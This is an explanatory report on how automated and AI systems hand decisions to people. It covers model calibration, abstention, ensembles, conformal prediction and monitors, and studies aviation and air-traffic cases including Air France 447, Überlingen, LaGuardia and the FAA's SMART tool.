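The largest Claude and Gemini models improved from one generation to the next, and the best of them roughly matched the volunteer. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly new model, had the worst calibration of the 15 models. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25 per cent or above 80 per cent, and the figure had little relation to whether the answer was right. Five of the models scored worse than honest guessing. The comparison with people is only rough, because it rests on one volunteer and 200 questions by a single author.

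Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* is a much harder test, with 2,500 questions written by specialists. Its calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so its figures run higher than an ECE. When the test first appeared, models were right less than 10 per cent of the time, with calibration errors above 80 points. In August 2025, the most accurate model on its leaderboard was right on 25 per cent of questions, with an error of 50 points. By autumn 2026, the leader was right on 55 per cent, with an error of 39 points.

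Higher accuracy can explain part of that fall without any improvement in self-assessment. A model that attached 97 per cent confidence to every answer would have an error of 92 points if it were right on 5 per cent of questions, and of 51 points if it were right on 46 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recorded the second pair of figures, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Another model on the 2026 leaderboard had almost the same accuracy but an error of only 20 points. Its average confidence can't have been above about 67 per cent, so it must have expressed far more doubt. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already reported lower errors in two OpenAI models than in their predecessors. Newer models have therefore improved, but unevenly, and the nine calibration errors listed for the ten most accurate models still range from 20 to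 57 points. Scale Labs gives no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries.

The test probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use. It includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, and overconfidence is worst on hard questions. Wikipedia reports an outside estimate that about 30 per cent of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If so, some answers counted as overconfident were right.

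Small models, which are the easiest to run on local equipment, give less reliable confidence ratings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion adjustable settings gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not their answers were right.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied EF-8B, a small model that forecasts news events. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93 per cent came true 70 per cent of the time, and those at 75 per cent came true 44 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is right. The probe's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy,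 was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the stated confidence. On questions from an unfamiliar sports source, the errors rose to 6.4 and 17.8 points. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a well-calibrated signal inside models that was almost unrelated to their stated confidence, and reduced the calibration error by adjusting the output to match that signal. Both methods need access to a model's internal workings, which hospitals and control centres that rent commercial models usually lack.

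### When low confidence is a good reason to abstain

Deferral can work with a badly calibrated model, provided that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. Doku gives the exact condition. Let c(x) be the confidence on case x, and let the machine keep only cases where c(x) is at least t. Its accuracy on those cases is

SA(t) = average accuracy over cases with c(x) ≥ t

Raising the threshold t never lowers SA(t) if and only if there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a range of confidence, from a to b, in which cases are right more often on average than cases with confidence of b or above. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of images when its confidence is between 80 and 90 per cent, but on only 70 per cent when its confidence is higher, because ink stains and other oddities get the highest scores. Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent would then send people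 the images the classifier handles better and leave it with those it handles worse.

The condition held in Doku's test, in which a program assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways derived from patients' records. The program was right on only 35 per cent of all cases. It was right on 86 per cent of those where its confidence was at least 0.6, and on 98.6 per cent where it was at least 0.95, but fewer than 1 case in 100 met the higher threshold. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 7.0 percentage points for patients with sparse records and 3.7 for the others.

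The condition failed on film ratings. Doku trained a program on older ratings, tested it on newer ones and measured confidence by the number of past ratings. The typical error was 1.027 stars when the program never abstained. It fell to 1.021 when the program abstained on the 10 per cent of cases with the lowest confidence, but rose to 1.035 when it abstained on 25 per cent. The program was highly confident about viewers with many old ratings, even if their tastes had since changed. Doku concludes that abstention works when the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, which a machine can count, and becomes unreliable when the world has changed. Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings did not help, because the program ranked the cases in the wrong order.

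This evidence is limited. The failure was found in one set of film ratings, and Doku ran every test on stored data. Like Chow's rule, the theorem does not cover who receives the other cases.

### Ensembles and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, with their probabilities averaged. The models mostly agree on familiar cases because they learned the same thing from the training examples, but they may generalise differently to unfamiliar ones. If three models put the chance of melanoma at 99, 60 and 15 per cent, the average is 58 per cent and the case goes to a dermatologist. In Doku's film test, leaving out the 25 per cent of cases on which five models disagreed most reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 stars. This was the best result of any method, though even here the error did not fall at every step.

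An ensemble gives no warning when all its members make the same mistake. If every member has learned that dark, irregular spots are melanomas, all of them will misjudge the ink stain with high confidence. *DEGRE*, by Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, trains a small network to predict from the ensemble's averaged probabilities whether its answer is wrong. On one set of chest X-rays, a five-member ensemble with an ordinary threshold handed over 9.5 per cent of images and was right on 99.7 per cent of the rest. With the extra network, it was just as accurate but handed over only 4.3 per cent. The network still can't detect every disagreement, because its inputs are the same whether all five members give a probability of 60 per cent or three give 100 and two give 0.

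A detector of unfamiliar inputs estimates how much a case differs from the training data, regardless of the model's answer. Nguyen Hong and colleagues sorted the X-rays that each method rejected into unfamiliar images, ambiguous images and plain failures of the model. The ordinary threshold rejected 35 ambiguous images and 5 failures but no unfamiliar images. ODIN, a well-known detector, rejected 14 unfamiliar images and 5 failures but no ambiguous images. The new network rejected images of all three kinds (9 unfamiliar, 6 ambiguous and 3 failures), but fewer failures than the other two methods.

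Detectors can also hand off so many cases needlessly that they become useless. One detector, which uses an "energy score" calculated from the network's raw outputs, rejected more than 93 per cent of images on each of six data sets when combined with the five-member ensemble.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones, with a mathematical guarantee. The developer chooses a tolerated rate of misses, α, and sets aside some cases with known answers, called calibration cases. In the simplest version, each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction.

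With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of scores, so it falls within the first 90 with a probability of 90 per cent. In general, if Γ(x) is the set for case x and y the true answer,

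P(y ∈ Γ(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The method works however overconfident the model is, because the calibration cases show how often it is wrong. A poor model produces larger sets.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use the size of the set to decide whether to hand a case to a person. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so an answer needs a share of at least 0.3 to enter the set. If the model gives a mole shares of 0.95 for "harmless" and 0.05 for "melanoma", only "harmless" enters the set, and the model decides. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, both answers enter, and the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those two apart. A lower α enlarges the sets, so more cases go to people.

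The method does not require training a deferral rule. On the HAM10000 skin images, it used 840 labels from each simulated expert, while the learning-to-defer methods used 8,000. It was more accurate than all of those methods with two of the three models tested.

Its guarantee holds only on average over all cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 scans are ordinary and 100 show a rare condition. If the sets contain the correct answer for 95 per cent of the ordinary scans and 45 per cent of the rare ones, they contain it for 855 + 45 = 900 scans in total. This meets the promised 90 per cent, even though the sets miss the correct answer for 55 of the 100 rare scans.

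The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases that the machine keeps. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 scans have sets with more than one answer, and all of those sets contain the truth. All 100 misses then fall among the 600 scans with a single answer, so the machine errs on 17 per cent of the scans it decides alone, even though α is 10 per cent.

The proof also requires the calibration cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If a hospital changes its scanner, the model may give the correct answer a low score far more often than before, but the cut-off stays the same. An ink stain with a 99.995 per cent score for melanoma would produce a set with one answer, so the case would not go to a dermatologist. Doku notes that adaptive versions can often restore the statistical guarantee when data drift,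 by changing the calibration procedure. But they generally need recent cases with known answers to adjust to the change, and missile warning lacks such cases.

### Switching policy and adding a monitor

A deferral rule that works in normal conditions may be wrong when conditions change. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) propose that a system switch deferral policies according to its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge rather than chance. They report that their two versions of this approach detected fraud better than existing methods and improved calibration. The switch still depends on an estimate of that uncertainty, so if the estimate stays low when conditions change, the old policy will stay in place.

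Another option is to have a separate program check the model's answers. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to fail on the same cases:

P(both wrong) = P(model wrong) × P(monitor wrong, given that the model is wrong)

Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases and the monitor on 100. If their errors are independent, the monitor is wrong on 10 per cent of the model's errors, so 5 go undetected. If both learned from the same images, the monitor might be wrong on 60 per cent of the model's errors, and 30 would go undetected. If the monitor is wrong on all 50, it catches none of them. The monitor's overall error rate is 10 per cent in all three scenarios, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

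Real monitors usually fall between these extremes. Separate training data helps, and so does a separate source of information, which is why missile-warning systems compare satellite data with radar data. A doctor is not an independent monitor if the machine has already influenced their judgement.

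## Does the person who takes over correct the error?

A handoff prevents an error only if the person who takes over gets the case right. Her chance of error, h in the cost rule, can be much higher at that moment than in ordinary work. The machine may have been doing the task for hours, so she may be out of practice and not know what has just happened. If she can see the machine's answer, it may also influence hers.

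### Bainbridge's argument

According to Bainbridge's paper on the ironies of automation, many designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation weakens the abilities they need for both.

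Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from his own correction. Something is usually wrong with the plant when he takes over, so he needs more skill than in normal operation.

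Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

A person who takes over also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act at once does so with very little information.

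Watching for failures is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

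She concludes that the most reliable automation may require the most operator training, because operators so rarely get to practise taking over. She drew on other researchers' studies and did not test the whole argument herself. Her examples involve older automation, not machine learning.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's automation was rule-based. The table is based on the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

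| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A copilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speed readings |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays are correct again |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain, who had been resting, returns to the cockpit |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

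The autopilot probably disconnected because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate airspeed. Automatic thrust control disconnected seconds later. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

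The aircraft needed little immediate correction. In a simulation without any pilot input, it rolled gradually to the left but its altitude changed only slightly. The copilot at the controls made large control movements and raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. When his colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, he made corrections that were too small.

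When the stall warning sounded, the copilot flying the aircraft selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft stalled, and by the time the captain returned it was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The captain had missed everything since the autopilot disconnected. The BEA points out that he would have had to question the copilots to work out what had happened, and there was no time. The plant operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves at least 15 minutes for a similar task.

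The design of the stall warning made the situation harder to understand. The software ignored the angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the wings' angle to the air, when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. Engineers had added this rule to prevent false alarms, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly. In the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

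The handoff was also unclear. The computers had detected inconsistent speed measurements, but the messages on the crew's display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The crew noticed that the speeds were missing but never began the procedure for unreliable speed readings, which gives set values for the nose angle and thrust.

The recorders show what the pilots did and said, but not why. BEA suggests that the copilot may have been following the flight director, a pair of bars on his display that show which way to steer. The bars had disappeared and reappeared, and when the stall warning started they indicated that he should raise the nose. If he followed them, this was automation bias. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since pilots had learned to associate its shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall. Or he may not have taken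 in the warning at all.

BEA's findings only partly support the claim, often made, that the accident is an example of skill lost through automation. Neither copilot had practised manual flying at high altitude, so they may never have acquired the skill. BEA criticised training that limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills, but it did not measure whether these two had become worse at flying.

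BEA also studied 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft stayed within the limits of safe flight. But BEA found no sign that any of the crews followed the procedure for unreliable speed, and four did not recognise the problem. On another flight, in 2003, the pilots also raised the nose sharply, but they pushed it down firmly when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. These cases suggest that crews often keep control without a correct diagnosis. BEA could study only flights with enough data, so the cases do not show how often crews fail.

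### Alarm fatigue

People who get too many false or unnecessary alarms may stop responding to them, which is called alarm fatigue. BEA cites research showing that operators may ignore warnings that are harsh, rare and unreliable, and that people absorbed in a visual task can fail to notice a sound. On Air France 447, a different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The stall warning had sounded twice for about a second or less just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made the crew less likely to believe it later.

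BEA compared accounts from 17 similar events and found that many other crews had considered the stall warning inconsistent with the situation. At cruising altitude, moderate turbulence can briefly trigger the warning when the normal protections are off, although the flight is in no danger. BEA concluded that such alarms probably reduce pilots' trust in a warning they almost never hear otherwise.

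Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a system checks 10,000 situations, of which 10 are emergencies. It detects 9 of them and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100 times. Only 9 of the 109 alarms are real, so someone who ignored every alarm would be right 92 per cent of the time and would miss every emergency.

This makes needless handoffs more harmful than the cost rule implied. In the earlier example, 200 needless handoffs did as much harm as 3 errors. If those handoffs also raise the person's error rate from 1 to 3 per cent on 500 other cases that do need her judgement, they cause another 10 errors. A designer who ignores this effect will set a threshold that produces too many handoffs.

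### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Together they yielded 370 comparisons, which the researchers put on a common scale called Hedges' g:

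g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. A g of −0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation lower. The full formula for g also includes a small correction for small samples. If a 95 per cent range in the table includes zero, the result could be due to chance.

| Comparison | g | 95% range |
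|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

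People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both only where people were better than the AI at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

Two of the experiments illustrate this. Both used the same interface and pool of participants, and in both the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI advice. For photographs of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with advice.

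A short calculation shows what a person must do to improve on the machine. Let p be the machine's chance of error, as before. Let a be the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and b the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The error rate of the two together is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

This is lower than p when pa > (1 − p)b, or

a/b > (1 − p)/p

A person who takes over from a machine that is right 73 per cent of the time must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one (0.73/0.27), or she will introduce more errors than she corrects. On the bird photographs, people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 photographs. On the hotel reviews, people introduced 4 more errors per 100 reviews than they corrected.

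If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a person who checks it reduces the number of errors only if the share of wrong answers she corrects is more than 99 times the share of right answers she spoils. Suppose she corrects 80 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 2 per cent of right ones. Over 1,000 cases with a machine that is right 73 per cent of the time, she corrects 216 errors and introduces about 15. With the 99 per cent machine, she corrects 8 and introduces about 20, so she increases the number of errors although her judgement is no worse.

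A reviewer's judgement would probably get worse as the machine improves. Visual-search experiments have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who sees one wrong answer in 100 has little reason to expect the next answer to be wrong, so she is likely to catch a smaller share of the errors.

Her review is still worthwhile if each of the 8 errors she corrects would have killed someone and the 20 she introduces only cause delays. The experiments measured overall accuracy or quality, so a combination that scored worse on average could still have prevented more of the most harmful errors.

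The meta-analysis has other limits as a guide to handoffs. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is more like a doctor reviewing advice than a pilot whose autopilot has disconnected. Results also varied widely when the combinations were compared with the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7 per cent of that variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average cannot predict how a particular system will perform. The experiments also predate current AI models. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, more combinations may do worse than the AI alone.

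### Do the remedies work?

Designers often try to improve people's judgement by showing them the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly changed how well people and machines performed together. They suggest that researchers give these features less attention and instead study how to divide the work. Their result is an average, so a well-calibrated confidence score could still help in a particular system, but developers should not assume that an explanation will help people catch errors.

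Another option is to assign each part of a task in advance to whichever partner does it better. Only 3 of the 106 experiments tried this. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the range was −0.42 to 0.87, so the benefit remains unproven. People could also still face Bainbridge's problem if their part of the task seldom arises.

People can also monitor the machine independently by recording their own answer before its answer can influence them. With the error rates used earlier (5 per cent for the machine and 10 per cent for the monitor), the two disagree on about 14 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the person can concentrate on those. The person still has to judge them well, because the machine is right on 9.5 of them.

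This takes time. Bainbridge describes an experiment, reported by Ephrath in 1980, in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work. Forcing people to wait before they can accept an answer also takes time, and it helps only if they use the wait to examine the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare the effects of either method. Neither method would suit an emergency like the one on Air France 447, where the crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

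To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge proposed giving them manual control for a short period in every shift, or simulator practice if that is impossible. She gave no measurements of how much either would help. Manual control can also reduce performance while it lasts. In experiments by Ephrath and Young that she cites, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. Manual practice therefore fits best into quiet periods.

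Simulator practice was not enough for the crew of Air France 447. All three pilots had practised handling unreliable speed readings during the 2008–2009 training season. BEA explained that crews in such exercises knew roughly which failure to expect, and that the simulated fault could appear as a simple disagreement between instruments, without the many warnings of the real event. It recommended that pilots regularly practise recognising a stall and recovering from it by hand, including at high altitude.

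Bainbridge had already noted that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. She therefore wanted operators to learn general strategies, and to practise a few responses until they could use them to gain time to think. She argued that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. She concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

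## What happens when automation errs in air traffic control?

Air traffic control prevents collisions in three layers, each acting with less time left before a possible collision. A planner who changes a departure time has hours to notice a mistake. Two airliners flying head-on, each at 480 knots, close 16 nautical miles every minute, so a controller who spots the conflict 2 minutes ahead has 32 miles to work with, and pilots who get a command 35 seconds ahead have about 9. Automation has the most authority in the last layer, which fits Bainbridge's argument that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response.

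| Layer | Time ahead | Main automation | Machine learning in use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning traffic flow | Weeks to hours | Forecasts of congestion, such as SMART | Yes | Traffic managers |
| Keeping aircraft apart | Minutes | Conflict alerts on the controller's screen | Mostly in research | The controller |
| Avoiding a collision | Seconds | TCAS, in the cockpit | No | TCAS chooses the manoeuvre and the pilot flies it |

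TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, follows written rules. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. From the distance r and the closing speed v, it estimates the time left:

τ = r / v

At cruising altitude, TCAS warns the crew of nearby traffic when τ, the estimated time to closest approach, falls to about 48 seconds, and commands a climb or descent at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets a climb command and the other a descent command.

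### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under a single controller in Zurich, who was working at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his display. It had also cut the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict could not reach him.

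| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 s | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | The controller, unaware of the TCAS commands, repeats his order |
| 22 s | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

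The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the crew continued to descend as the controller had ordered. The aircraft would probably have passed at different heights if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The cockpit automation was right in this case, but its plan failed because people overruled it.

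The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whether to obey TCAS or the controller. International guidance did not settle the question, and their airline's manual treated TCAS as a backup to the controller. In October 2002, German investigators recommended that pilots obey a TCAS command whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, made this explicit in its procedures the following year. Once a pilot reports a TCAS command, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

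It makes sense to give TCAS priority over the controller because the two aircraft's units coordinate their commands, whereas the controller usually learns of those commands only when a pilot reports them by radio. TCAS also updates its estimate about once a second, more often than the radar picture on a controller's screen. It can still be wrong, for example if the other aircraft's transponder reports a false altitude. The rule still gives TCAS priority because a crew has no time to check its command, and because a crew that departs from the command can cancel out the other crew's avoiding manoeuvre.

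### The warnings at LaGuardia

TCAS does not protect aircraft from vehicles on a runway. On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck that a controller had just cleared to cross the runway. Both pilots died. The sequence of events below comes from the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

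| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 33 s | Red lights come on where the taxiway meets the runway |
| 28 s | The truck's crew answers the controller, then asks to cross |
| 20 s | The controller clears the truck while the jet is 130 feet above the ground |
| 17 s | The truck starts to move |
| About 12 s | The controller instructs another aircraft, then tells the truck to stop |
| 7 s | The jet touches down as the truck passes the line where vehicles must wait |
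| 4 s | The controller tells the truck again to stop |
| 3 s | The red lights go out |

LaGuardia's surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with radio signals to show controllers where aircraft and vehicles are. It is conventional tracking software with written alert rules, and it should sound an alarm when two tracks are about to conflict. It gave no alarm that night. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, and they were so close together that their radar echoes kept merging and separating. ASDE-X could not form high-confidence tracks, so it displayed two targets instead of seven and predicted no conflict.

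This is a failure of abstention. The software correctly assigned low confidence to the vehicles' positions but did not warn the controller that they were uncertain. The controller received no alert, just as when the runway is clear. An alarm for every doubtful track would risk alarm fatigue, but a display marker for "vehicles here, positions uncertain" might have been a compromise.

The red lights did work. ASDE-X also controls them, but they need only the track of the landing aircraft, which had a transponder. They were on before the truck's crew asked to cross and stayed on until the truck was almost at the runway. Much like the Tupolev's crew, the truck's crew had a spoken clearance from a person and an automatic signal that contradicted it. They followed the clearance, and the preliminary report does not explain why.

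Other warnings reached people but had no effect in time. The operator of the truck's water turret heard "stop stop stop" on the radio but did not know whom the controller meant. He understood only when the next call named his truck, and then noticed that it had entered the runway. The jet's cockpit recorder picked up the clearance for the truck to cross, so the pilots could have heard it, but they were seconds from landing. A tablet in the truck showed nearby aircraft and could warn that the truck was approaching a runway, but it could not detect an impending collision.

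It is uncertain whether an ASDE-X alarm would have saved the pilots. The controller noticed his error about 8 seconds after giving the clearance, so an alarm would have gained time only if it had sounded before then. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators needed to do more work on this question, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She also said transponders should be standard equipment on airport vehicles. The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says* reports that the FAA had recommended them for emergency vehicles in May 2025. A month after the collision, the airport's operator had still made no equipment changes.

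The controller's workload may also have contributed to the collision. He was giving instructions on two radio frequencies because his only colleague in the tower was dealing with an emergency at a terminal. The NTSB found that two controllers were normally scheduled for that shift. CBS News' *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision* later cited a government source who said that two others had gone home early. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the accident.

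### AI agents in simulated airspace

A machine that kept aircraft apart by itself would take over the controller's main task. Project Bluebird is developing AI agents to do this. Its partners are NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the project's test environment, a simulation of the airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre. The simulation is probabilistic, so it can represent the uncertainty in how real aircraft fly. For example, two aircraft told to climb to the same altitude may reach it at different times because of their weight, the wind and how quickly the pilots respond.

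Qualified controllers watch an agent direct simulated traffic and judge its competence. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) reports that this assessment draws on a basic course for trainee controllers at NATS's college. The exam sets a clear standard, but a pass would mean less for an agent than for a trainee. Examiners can assume that a trainee who handles the set exercises will also understand an unusual request from a pilot, but they would have to test an agent on that separately.

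The project also aims to run what it calls the world's first live shadow trial of a sector, the block of airspace that one control position handles. In a shadow trial, an agent receives live traffic data and chooses instructions, but nobody sends them to the aircraft. The trial was still a plan in January 2026, so Bluebird's published work cannot yet show how well an agent performs with real traffic.

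A shadow trial can also test only single decisions, not an hour of decisions that build on each other. If the agent would turn an aircraft left but the controller turns it right, the agent's next decision is about traffic that its own choice would not have produced. Only a simulation can test the whole sequence, and only if the simulated aircraft behave like real ones. If an agent controlled a sector, a controller who took over would also have Bainbridge's problem of working out the positions and planned movements of a dozen or more aircraft she had not been directing.

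### What SMART does and does not decide

The planning layer already uses machine learning. In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract for two linked systems, which the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes. Flow Management Data and Services will estimate demand and capacity across the country for the FAA's command centre. SMART is an addition to that system. The contract is part of a larger one worth $875 million over 12 years, according to Ryan.

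Officials insist that controllers will keep their jobs. "AI is a tool, but we do not replace humans", Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. SMART's current design supports his claim, since it only makes suggestions and runs separately from the equipment in towers and en route centres. FedScoop reports that the tool is meant to cut delays, not to improve safety.

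An error by SMART would usually cause a delay or a wasted detour first. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress an example of a bad forecast, though not one produced by SMART. A storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport in Washington had to divert. Bedford argued that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around the storm. If SMART made the same kind of mistake, controllers would have to handle the diverted aircraft at short notice, even though the software is separate from their equipment.

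Alaska Airlines has used the company's earlier product, Flyways, since 2021 to suggest routes to its dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights, and credits it with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reports that the dispatchers were sceptical at first but came round fairly quickly once they saw the results. Their trust is reasonable if the advice stays good, but people also come to rely on a tool too much in this way, because a run of good suggestions is weak evidence of how it will perform in rare conditions. The dispatchers work for one airline, and sceptics doubt that the approach will scale up to all US airspace.

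There is little evidence from SMART itself. Ryan reports that it had helped reroute 180 flights by the time the FAA extended it nationwide on 10 November, saving each about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days. These results may show that the suggestions save time, but the sample is far too small to reveal a rare failure, and the figures don't include how often managers rejected a suggestion.

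The extension came 50 days into a planned validation period of 90 days. In a letter of 24 November, 24 House Democrats asked what performance data justified the extension and how the FAA measured the reliability of SMART's recommendations. At a hearing a week later, Bedford said that airlines and others had asked to try the tool on more routes and that a safety officer was working with the project, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none. Without benchmarks set in advance, the FAA could interpret almost any result as a success.

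The controllers' union said that it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing SMART, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a retired controller, told WWNO that he did not fear the tool would go rogue, because people would still keep aircraft apart. He considered the shortage of controllers a bigger problem and doubted that the tool would do much about it.

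### When the machine stops

Some automation hands over to people by stopping. On 28 August 2023, a NATS system that prepares flight plans for controllers received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two waypoints with the same name, one in North Dakota and one in France. The rule-based software confused them while working out where the flight would leave UK airspace, and produced a route that made no sense. It then stopped, as designed, rather than pass on data that might be wrong. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also stopped.

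Controllers kept their radar and radios, and the system had already processed enough flight plans for about four more hours. After that, staff had to enter plans by hand, at a small fraction of the automated rate. NATS limited flights to the number the manual process could handle, and hundreds of thousands of passengers faced delays or cancellations over the following days.

A backlog like this grows quickly. Suppose 300 plans arrive every hour and staff can enter 50. After four hours, 1,000 plans are waiting, and clearing them by hand would take another 20 hours even if no more arrived. The people who operated the manual fallback made no great mistake, but it had far too little capacity for the traffic.

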